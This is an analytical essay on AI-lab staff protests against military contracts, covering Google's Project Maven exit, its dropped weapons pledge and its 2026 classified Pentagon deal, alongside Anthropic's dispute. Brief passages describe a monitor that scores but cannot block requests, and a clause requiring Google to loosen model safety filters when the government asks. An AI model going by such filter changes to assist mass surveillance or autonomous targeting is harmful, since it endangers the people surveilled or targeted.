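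A legislature can repeal a law, delay it or never pass it. In 2026 the Trump administration was cutting back federal procurement rules while moving more decisions about AI into individual contracts. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes the dispute as a sign of gridlock in AI governance. If Reis is right that states would rather rely on large technology companies than restrain them, the gridlock will probably continue. Reis cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that the United States chose to exploit the internet for its own power rather than work with other states to regulate it. And if Bessent is right about China, an American law would restrain only the American side of the race.

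Governments can also use their legal powers to remove limits. Lawfare reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and said that no company could impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". His argument resembles Rozenshtein's but has the opposite practical effect, because Congress has passed very few limits on military AI, and a company that may not go beyond them can refuse almost nothing. Rozenshtein warns that existing surveillance law predates AI that can monitor millions of people at once. Until Congress acts, a lab's own limits may be the only ones. The law also helped to protect Anthropic's limits when a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction in March in the company's challenge to the designation.

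Protest can also help bring about legislation. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* describes several bills on military AI that members of Congress proposed after the Anthropic dispute became public. News reports about the military's use of Claude probably contributed as well, and the bills may not become law. Still, legislators rarely restrict a technology that nobody has complained about. Tillipman, who wants statutes, credits public backlash with the surveillance terms that OpenAI added to its Pentagon agreement within days. But she thinks this is a poor way to make policy, because those terms depend on laws that the government interprets for itself.

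### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about values, such as whether a company should be able to refuse its own government. The rest depends on five questions that the record can help to answer:

1. **Do gains last?** If labs usually withdraw their concessions once attention fades, the reversal argument is right. Concessions that survive a new contract or a new chief executive would count against it.
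2. **Has staff leverage fallen?** A smaller protest does not prove that it has, because employees may simply object less than they did in 2018. The better test is whether similar threats from similar staff now win less.
3. **Which way do large buyers push?** The Pentagon wanted fewer limits. Banks, hospitals and foreign governments may want more, and their combined spending is far larger than one defence contract.
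4. **Do ordinary buyers ask for safety at all?** A lab can't lose a sale over testing if its customers ask only about price, reliability and the privacy of their own data.
5. **Does law do better on the same outcomes?** A fair comparison sets a law against a protest that sought the same change, and counts the laws that governments delayed or never enforced along with the successes.

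## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, and what became of its promise

Google's exit from Project Maven is the best-known victory by staff at an AI company, and it happened long enough ago to show whether such victories last. In 2018, employees asked Google to end the contract and make a promise about all future ones. Google partly met both demands, but removed the promise from its website in February 2025.

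### What Google had agreed to do

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. According to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, it wanted software that could detect objects in as many as 38 categories and follow people as they came and went. Google said it was supplying open-source tools for unclassified data, and that the software flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". This didn't reassure many employees, because software that helps analysts find objects could also help the military choose targets to bomb.

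Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. But in September 2017 Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, had told colleagues that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, according to emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Black expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless" because Google needed it to win larger contracts.

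The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's own expected revenue, but Black's wording could also mean the whole programme's budget. In that case, if Google had kept the 50% to 60% share it had in the first deal, it would have earned $125 million to $150 million a year, still more than twelve times its initial $10 million a year.

Google held the contract through another company, ECS Federal, and its terms did not allow either side to announce it alone. Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, warned in the same emails that the subject was "red meat to the media".

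### From the leak to the withdrawal

Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, a feature that would have kept a government customer's data on physically separate machines. One anonymous employee told Bloomberg News that the engineers' superiors postponed the work, while another said the engineers only got it scaled back (*Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts*, 2018). Several of the employees who spoke to Bloomberg believed the refusal set off the larger protest.

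Most of the company learned about Maven in late February, when an employee wrote about it on Google's internal social network without permission. The press reported it in March. Staff then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google cancel the project immediately and that it publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (South Asia Citizens Wire, *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war*, 2018).

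By early April the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. It had nearly 4,000 by May and eventually almost 5,000. Four thousand was only about 5% of Google's full-time staff, but the signatories included dozens of senior engineers.

Besides collecting signatures, the organisers raised Maven at every weekly company meeting, kept count of the people who quit over it and handed out stickers (Kowitt, 2019, *Inside Google’s Civil War*). A few employees refused to interview job candidates. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that more than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition.

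Google made concessions in stages. In April, Greene told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them (Meyer, 2018, *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury*). By May, about a dozen employees had resigned in protest, but Gizmodo (2018) judged that the pressure had done little to change Google's position. One of those who resigned had realised they could no longer recommend the company to others. On 1 June, Greene announced that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in 2019.

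### What the AI Principles ruled out

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018. They consisted of seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

- Technology likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a serious risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it.
- Weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury".
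- Technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
- Technology whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The weapons ban depended on the words "principal purpose". Software that labels objects in drone footage has other purposes, so Google could have argued that Maven itself was allowed. Employees noticed this at once, and one called the principles "a hollow PR statement" in Gizmodo's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*. The surveillance ban was no firmer, because it depended on international norms. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had helped write an open letter against Maven, pointed out that governments disagree about what those norms are.

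Google also listed the military work it meant to continue, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. It gave no outsider the power to check whether it followed its rules, although Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for independent review.

The staff therefore got less than they had asked for. They had demanded immediate cancellation, but Greene wrote on Google's behalf that the company "honors its contracts", and it kept working for the Pentagon until March 2019. They had also asked for a ban on all warfare technology that would cover contractors as well as Google, but got a narrower ban that covered only Google.

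### Why Google gave way

Google's sales team had expected Maven to grow, and its executives were still defending the project in the spring. Nothing in the record suggests that Google was already planning to leave when its staff objected. In the invented Larkfield case, by contrast, the letter proved nothing because the sales team had already given up on the renewal. The protest is by far the best explanation for Google's withdrawal, but several other things helped the protesters win.

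Google expected only $15 million in revenue from the first Maven contract. If each resignation cost it $1.5 million, the figure used for the imaginary lab Calder, a dozen would have cost $18 million. Future contracts were worth far more, but Google probably hoped to give up Maven and keep working with the Pentagon, since it was still pursuing other defence contracts that summer. If so, the concession looked much cheaper to its managers than Black's figures suggest.

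**The publicity was bad.** Greene told staff that the backlash had hurt the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). In an email a week later, she admitted that her $9 million figure had been wrong and said she had delayed correcting it for fear of starting another "press cycle". Employees had caused much of the publicity, so this isn't really a rival explanation. It fits King's account of how protests do damage through the press.

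**Google needed AI researchers.** Pichai said later in 2018, "We don't run the company by referendum," and that he had listened to people who were building AI. He had a reason to play down the petition, since crediting it might have encouraged another. But if he was telling the truth, a few scarce specialists influenced him more than the thousands of employees who signed, as Belfield's argument would predict.

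Amazon and Microsoft, whose staff protested less loudly, both reportedly took on more Maven work after Google left, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. But both already had the certificates for handling sensitive government data that Google lacked, so the protest was not the only difference between the companies.

### The JEDI bid

Four months after publishing its principles, Google pulled out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The evidence that staff pressure caused this withdrawal is much weaker than it is for Maven, though people often count it as a second victory for the staff.

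Google gave two reasons for dropping out of the bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract, both quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*. It could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. It also said it would have bid for some of the work if the Pentagon had split the contract between several companies. A company with a serious ethical objection to JEDI would not have wanted part of it. Competitors also thought Amazon was the likely winner, so Google may have been dropping a bid it expected to lose. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, noted the odd timing of the withdrawal, four days before the deadline.

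The nine engineers may have contributed by delaying the air gap, a feature that would have helped Google qualify. But it was not technically difficult, and Google could have found others to build it.

Later events also suggest that the terms mattered more than the principles. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, and in December 2022 it split the replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Google accepted its share while the weapons pledge was still on its website.

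### Maven after Google

The military kept using Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, according to Lawfare. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and its Maven work stopped. Engineers who only wanted their own code out of the drone war therefore had to wait more than a year and a half after Greene's announcement.

Google kept some ties to military drone work in 2019. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, emailed staff that March to say that an unnamed company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service, without the AI tools. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new company. Google's venture capital arm, Gradient Ventures, was also backing start-ups that analysed drone footage for the military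 and police. Some employees told The Intercept (2019) that this looked like a way around Google's commitment to vet and disclose such work.

Other contractors wanted to work on Maven. Anduril, a young defence company, had won a contract by March 2019, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main industry partner soon after Google left, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

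Google had worked on software to recognise objects, while Palantir built the system in which commanders see the results, which it had started on in 2018. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that Palantir took over Google's job. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, also doubts that there was a simple handover, because public records do not show how much work Amazon and Microsoft continued to do.

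Use of Palantir's product, the Maven Smart System, has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract in 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said that it had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The same article reports that the contract's ceiling is now above $1 billion and that the system helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief said that it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other military data systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

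Google's departure may have delayed the project, since the Pentagon had to find someone else to maintain the algorithms, but it did not stop the work. In this case, those who say that a competitor will always take the contract were right.

### Less room to organise

After the protest, Google closed many of the internal channels that staff had used to organise, as Laura Nolan told Beatrice Nolan.

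Those channels had been essential in 2018, when employees learned of Maven from a post on the internal social network and could question the founders about it every week in front of the whole company.

Google tightened control in response to harassment and leaks as well as protest. Its message boards had become a place for harassment, and some employees had leaked colleagues' comments to hostile websites, which led to violent threats. By May 2019, new rules banned slurs and required a trained moderator for every online group. Leaks also damaged the weekly meetings. In August 2018, someone leaked a discussion to a reporter while it was still going on, and Colin McMillen, then a Google engineer, told Kowitt that nothing interesting would be said at the meetings again.

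Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, who helped organise the 2018 walkout over sexual harassment, accused Google in April 2019 of punishing them for it, which Google denied. In 2024, Google fired 28 employees after protests over its cloud contract with Israel, and Pichai told the rest that Google "is a business" and not a place to "use the company as a personal platform", according to Fortune (2024). An employee who wanted to start another letter like the Maven one would now have fewer ways to reach colleagues and more reason to worry about being fired.

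### How the pledge disappeared

In February 2025, Google rewrote its AI Principles around the broad themes of innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It replaced the list of applications it would not pursue with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", quoted by the Jersey Evening Post (2025).

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis explained the revision in Google's *Responsible AI*. They gave three main reasons:

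1. AI had developed quickly since 2018, from a research topic into a general technology as widespread as mobile phones.
2. Governments and international bodies had since published common frameworks that companies could follow.
3. Countries were competing for leadership in AI. Democracies should lead, and companies and governments that shared their values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

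Only the third reason does much to justify dropping a ban on weapons. The spread of AI to ordinary products does not make it safer in weapons. The frameworks do not replace the ban either. Google bases its own reporting on a framework from the US standards agency NIST, but that framework is a voluntary guide to managing risk and does not prohibit weapons. The argument about democracies is serious, and some people who dislike autonomous weapons would accept it. But Google could also have made it in 2018, when Pentagon officials were already talking about an AI arms race.

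Manyika and Hassabis never mentioned that Google had removed the pledge. Google kept softer versions of two of the four original limits, promising to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It dropped the specific bans on weapons and surveillance, the two most closely connected to Maven.

By then Google had been rebuilding its military business for years. According to the newsletter Memorandum, it was the first AI supplier on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform, by December 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

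### How deep the change went, and how long it lasted

| What staff won | Depth | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| An end to the Maven contract | The sale itself, although Google completed the contract and still sold ordinary cloud computing to its successor | Since March 2019, although the 2026 agreement permits similar work |
| A ban on AI for weapons | Words | June 2018 to February 2025 |
| A ban on AI for surveillance outside international norms | Words | June 2018 to February 2025 |

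The staff deserve credit for the result in the first row. Their petition, signed by about one employee in twenty, made Google abandon a contract that its sales team expected to multiply in value. This is strong evidence that staff can end a particular sale, at least when the sale is small and the company needs their skills.

The promise lasted six years and eight months. It is hard to say how much it achieved. Google may have turned down weapons work that the public never heard about, and Beatrice Nolan reports that the revolt left the company wary of defence projects. But the promise did not stop Google from joining the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022, and its wording might not have ruled out another project like Maven.

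The promise was weak from the start. The 2018 letter had asked Google to enforce its policy as well as publish it, but no customer, court or employee ever gained the power to hold the company to it. When Google's leaders decided they wanted more military work, they could change the policy by editing a web page.

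## Staff opposition to the military contracts of 2026

In 2018, Google's staff objected to a single military contract, Maven, and the company gave it up. In 2026, the Pentagon wanted every major lab to accept a clause allowing any lawful use of their models, and employees of rival companies organised against it together. Google still accepted the clause on 27 April. Because both protests involved Google, comparing them is the best available test of whether staff have lost leverage.

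### The open letter and the court brief

The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" appeared in late February, while Anthropic faced a Pentagon deadline to drop its limits. In it, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). They wanted both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They argued that the tactic would work only while none of them knew where the others stood.

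The open letter from Google and OpenAI employees had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A day later, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total was nearly 900 by 10 March and later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Only current employees could sign, but they could keep their names private.

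By then the plan had already failed, because OpenAI, one of the two companies, had given in and announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February. Most people signed after that. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal.

Some Google staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for limits like Anthropic's: no surveillance of Americans with Google's Gemini models, and no autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Decoder reported more than 100 signatories. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who organised the letter, says in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that it reached about 250 within a day or two. He later regretted asking Google to protect only Americans from surveillance, because this made a concession before any bargaining had begun.

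On 9 March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against its designation as a supply chain risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that they filed it within hours of the lawsuit. They signed in a personal capacity and, according to OnMSFT, called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power" and argued that the Pentagon had other options if it disliked Anthropic's terms. Because the signatories were helping a competitor, it is hard to dismiss their argument as their employers' commercial interest.

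On 18 March, the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the brief had added to their worries. Turner had recruited Dean and 8 of the 18 DeepMind signatories, so he thinks his campaign contributed to the hesitation. That is plausible, and Google did sign two months after OpenAI. But officials who feared that Google would back out also had a reason to insist on terms that made backing out harder, so the protest may have delayed Google's deal without improving it.

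### What Google agreed to

More than 600 Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter on Monday 27 April asking him to refuse all classified work. Gizmodo's *Google Signs Pentagon AI Deal Despite Employee Backlash* notes that directors and vice presidents were among them. Google signed the Pentagon deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

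The agreement amended an existing contract. It lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The news site The Information obtained some of the wording, and three provisions matter most:

- **Surveillance and weapons.** The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" two things "without appropriate human oversight and control": mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons, including the selection of their targets. The wording appears in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.
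- **Control.** Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
- **Filters.** Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher, considers the first provision unenforceable because of the word "should". In a contract, "should not" only expresses a preference, while "shall not" creates a duty and gives the other side a claim if it is breached. The Pentagon could therefore use Gemini for mass surveillance without breaching the agreement, even if Google objected. Another weakness, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, is that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person is involved between identifying a target and ordering fire.

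The third provision also weakens the technical safeguards. Bullock notes in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that mass surveillance and autonomous targeting "can both be lawful under some circumstances". Suppose an intelligence office buys Americans' location records from a data broker, which legal experts say current law allows, and asks Gemini to work out who attends which political meetings. If Gemini refuses, the office can ask Google to change the filter, and on Bullock's reading Google would have to help.

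OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Beatrice Nolan that Google's terms looked "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. But OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine the company's assurances.

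### Google's defence

Google did not announce the deal to its staff. Turner learned of it from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m. The closest thing to an announcement was a note in that day's routine newsletter, in which Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, supported a "consensus" on lawful use but did not mention a contract. After the press reported the deal, Walker told staff in a memo, "We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days", according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*.

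Google described itself as part of "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security, in a statement carried by the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google may well believe this, but it did not require the Pentagon to rule out such uses.

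Managers also reassured staff that the military would get only API access, which normally lets the developer check requests for abuse. Turner guesses that Google will place servers inside the military's isolated network. The Pentagon would then technically have "API access", but Google would not see any of its requests.

Hassabis's argument that democracies should lead in AI is a good reason to sell to the Pentagon, but a weaker reason to sell without limits, since Google could have offered to allow some uses and not others. Google could reply that the Pentagon would have rejected that offer, as Turner concedes.

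Google did turn down other military work that year. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that turns spoken commands into instructions for drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The open letters came later, so they can't explain the withdrawal. The 2018 protest might explain it indirectly, because Google built up its ethics reviews after Maven. If so, the protest was still affecting Google's decisions after the weapons pledge had ended.

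The same process is of little use against the April agreement. Reviewers can reject a drone contest because they know what the product is for, but they can't weigh the benefits and harms of a general-purpose model if the customer may use it for any lawful purpose without telling them which.

### Turner's framework

Turner had spent the spring trying to get Google to adopt limits before it signed anything. He had begun in January, after federal officers killed two people, by trying to end Google's sales to US immigration agencies. In February he turned to its negotiations with the Pentagon. When he posted a warning about them in an internal DeepMind channel, more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He then asked them privately to sign the letter to Dean, because he understood that Google disapproved of organising in large channels.

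Turner's plan depended on Dean threatening to leave. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner thought losing him would badly damage Gemini. Turner lined up several senior colleagues as support, but he didn't want the threat to depend on them because Google could offer each one a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the rest would doubt one another and the coalition would collapse. A single person whose departure was enough on its own would be harder to buy off this way.

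Turner also wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for. If Dean merely told Pichai not to sign a bad deal, Turner expected a bad deal with better wording. So he took holiday to write a 25-page framework, and experts in military and surveillance law reviewed it. It would have worked as follows:

1. Contracts would rule out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence.
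2. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud division, to advise on contracts. It could delay a deal by no more than ten days.
3. Managers could overrule the body, but the decision would appear in a yearly report to all AI staff.
4. Managers could also dissolve it, but only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found.

The last two rules were a response to Google's dropping its weapons pledge in 2025 without mentioning it. The framework would have made a reversal slower and more embarrassing, which is about as much as an internal rule can do, but it would not have stopped a determined chief executive.

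Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but he did not take up the idea. On 1 April, Turner sent the framework directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who liked the framework but said an answer would take months. Google signed the deal less than four weeks after Turner's message to Hassabis, although managers had assured Turner throughout March that the company would never accept one like it.

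This is Turner's account, and the people he criticises might tell it differently. He won't describe what Dean said at lunch, and he infers that Dean never threatened to resign only because the contract contains no binding limit. Dean may have pushed hard in private and lost. Even so, the framework failed, although its author had the attention of DeepMind's chief executive and experts took the proposal seriously.

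### The resignations

Turner left on 9 June and published his account in July. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android phone software, also resigned in June. He said management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). When Turner wrote his account, he knew of nobody else who had left over the deal.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that military AI "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that other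 staff had left or were preparing to leave. Still, there are only three named Google resignations, compared with about a dozen by May 2018.

Dean left too, in August, to found a start-up with three senior colleagues. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge but acknowledged that no public evidence connects the departure to the Pentagon. Current and former staff gave Fortune (2026) other explanations for DeepMind's losses that summer: large cash offers from rivals, poor morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. If Dean did leave over the contract, he made no public demand that Google could have met to keep him.

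Liguori's resignation did produce one gain. She published a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that barred researchers for life from disparaging the company, and colleagues protested that it could silence warnings about AI risks. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google said in November it would ease the terms for new hires, and Steinhorn reports that it is also looking at changing existing contracts. The 2018 walkout ended similarly, with better employment terms and no change in what Google sold. The company gives up little in such concessions, but this one could matter later if it lets former staff speak about what they saw.

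### What a union ballot could compel

DeepMind staff in London have sought bargaining rights to press their objections. According to WIRED, they began organising in February 2025, when Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons. On 5 May 2026 they asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said staff wanted "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military" (Alliance News, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026).

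Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google says it acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles disputes over recognition (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot*, 2026, summarising WIRED's report).

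The committee must first decide whether the unions have enough support for a ballot. If it orders one and more people vote for recognition than against, Google will have to recognise the unions for 1,000 to 1,200 employees and negotiate over pay, hours and holiday, the subjects that compulsory recognition covers in Britain. It won't have to agree to anything or discuss whom it sells to. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind already makes this argument, and it is probably right on the law.

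The organisers also want staff to be able to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. Google might find this easier to accept than a demand to cancel a Pentagon contract, because it is closer to an ordinary working condition. But it would protect staff less than it would have in 2018, when an engineer could decline to work on Maven because it was a separate product. Someone who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for every customer, including the military, and can't refuse to help the military without refusing the job.

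A union could still give staff a way to reach one another that managers can't shut down, and it could organise a strike, though the ballot doesn't guarantee either. Liguori points out that chatbots need constant maintenance, which was also the first of Belfield's reasons for thinking AI staff were powerful. She does not claim that a strike is close. British law mainly protects strikes over employment terms and working conditions, so a strike called purely to end a military contract might expose the union to a lawsuit.

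### Why 2026 went differently from 2018

| | Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who signed | Nearly 4,000 by May, about 5% | About 1,000 by early May, roughly 0.5% |
| Size of the contract | $15 million for Google at first, with much more expected | No published value |
| Rivals | No rival had publicly accepted the same terms | OpenAI and xAI had already signed |
| Job security | Specialists scarce, few fears of dismissal | Layoffs and buyouts, but specialists still scarce |
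| Secrecy | An internal post told most of the company | No internal announcement |
| Risk in refusing | Losing later defence work | Losing defence work, and perhaps a designation like Anthropic's |

The 2026 percentage is based on an assumed workforce of about 190,000 at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The proportion of staff who signed was much higher within DeepMind, where many of the signatories worked. Still, a tenfold fall across the company is substantial.

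Secrecy explains part of the difference between 2018 and 2026. In 2018, Google staff learned of Maven about three months before the company decided to leave it, and they could question the founders every week. In 2026, one DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the April letter. But newspapers had covered the negotiations since February and hundreds of Google employees had already signed the joint letter, so any employee who followed the news could have joined in.

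Job security explains the restraint of Google's ordinary engineers better than that of DeepMind's researchers. Google fired 28 protesters in 2024 and has offered staff in five more countries money to leave since June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan*), so an ordinary engineer has good reason to keep quiet. DeepMind's researchers were in a stronger position because rivals were competing to hire them and, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Google's models were delayed and its stars were leaving. These researchers probably had as much bargaining power as in 2018, but few publicly threatened to use it.

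The size of the contract doesn't explain much either, because Google had more to lose by refusing than the contract itself was worth. In 2018 it could drop Maven and continue other work with the Pentagon. By April 2026, the department wanted the same clause in all its AI contracts, and had shown with Anthropic that it might punish a company for saying no. The comparison facing managers therefore needs another term. A company gives way to its staff when

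expected departures × cost of replacing each person + profit on lost sales > profit on the contract + chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

Calder, the imaginary lab, gave up a $30 million defence contract because keeping it would have cost $75 million in departures and lost sales. If its managers also saw a 5% chance that refusing would bring a designation costing $2 billion in profit, the expected cost of refusing would rise by $100 million to $130 million, and Calder would keep the contract. It would then take 77 departures to make Calder refuse, up from 11.

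Rivals' deals also weakened the staff's position. Once OpenAI and xAI had signed, only Anthropic would have been refusing alongside Google, and the Pentagon would still have had other suppliers. The February letter was meant to prevent this, but it failed within hours, when OpenAI made its deal. The threat of retaliation and the rivals' deals together best explain why Google held firm in April.

Rivals' acceptance of the Pentagon's clause and the designation of an American lab can't fully explain why Google stopped giving in to its staff, because it had stopped before either happened. In 2024, DeepMind staff sent a letter asking for a review of military customers' use of their technology and for a new governance body. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. Google's leaders had by then decided that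 they wanted military business, and the letter did not change their minds.

Protest letters achieve less than they did in 2018. It is harder to say whether a credible threat to resign would also achieve less, because the 2026 protesters never made one on a significant scale. The dozen people who resigned over Maven left while Google was still deciding, whereas Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori left after it had signed the 2026 contract.

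## The Pentagon as a customer that wants fewer limits

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms two months before Google signed its own agreement in April 2026, although Anthropic was willing to supply the military in most respects. Google's managers had therefore already seen what the department did to a lab that refused. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the department's response.

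### The limits in Anthropic's contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

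Anthropic gave the military looser rules than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

Both limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A monitor in Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but it could not block requests, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The limits mattered only if officials felt bound by the contract, and their effort to remove the limits suggests that they did.

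### The demand and the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing the department, its contractors and their subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In a January order, Hegseth extended the demand to every AI contract, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*).

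Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, so the Pentagon got much of what it wanted through ordinary bargaining. The company kept two restrictions, on autonomous weapons and surveillance, for different reasons. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that a better model might remove. It also argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was never written to address, a problem that would get worse as models improve.

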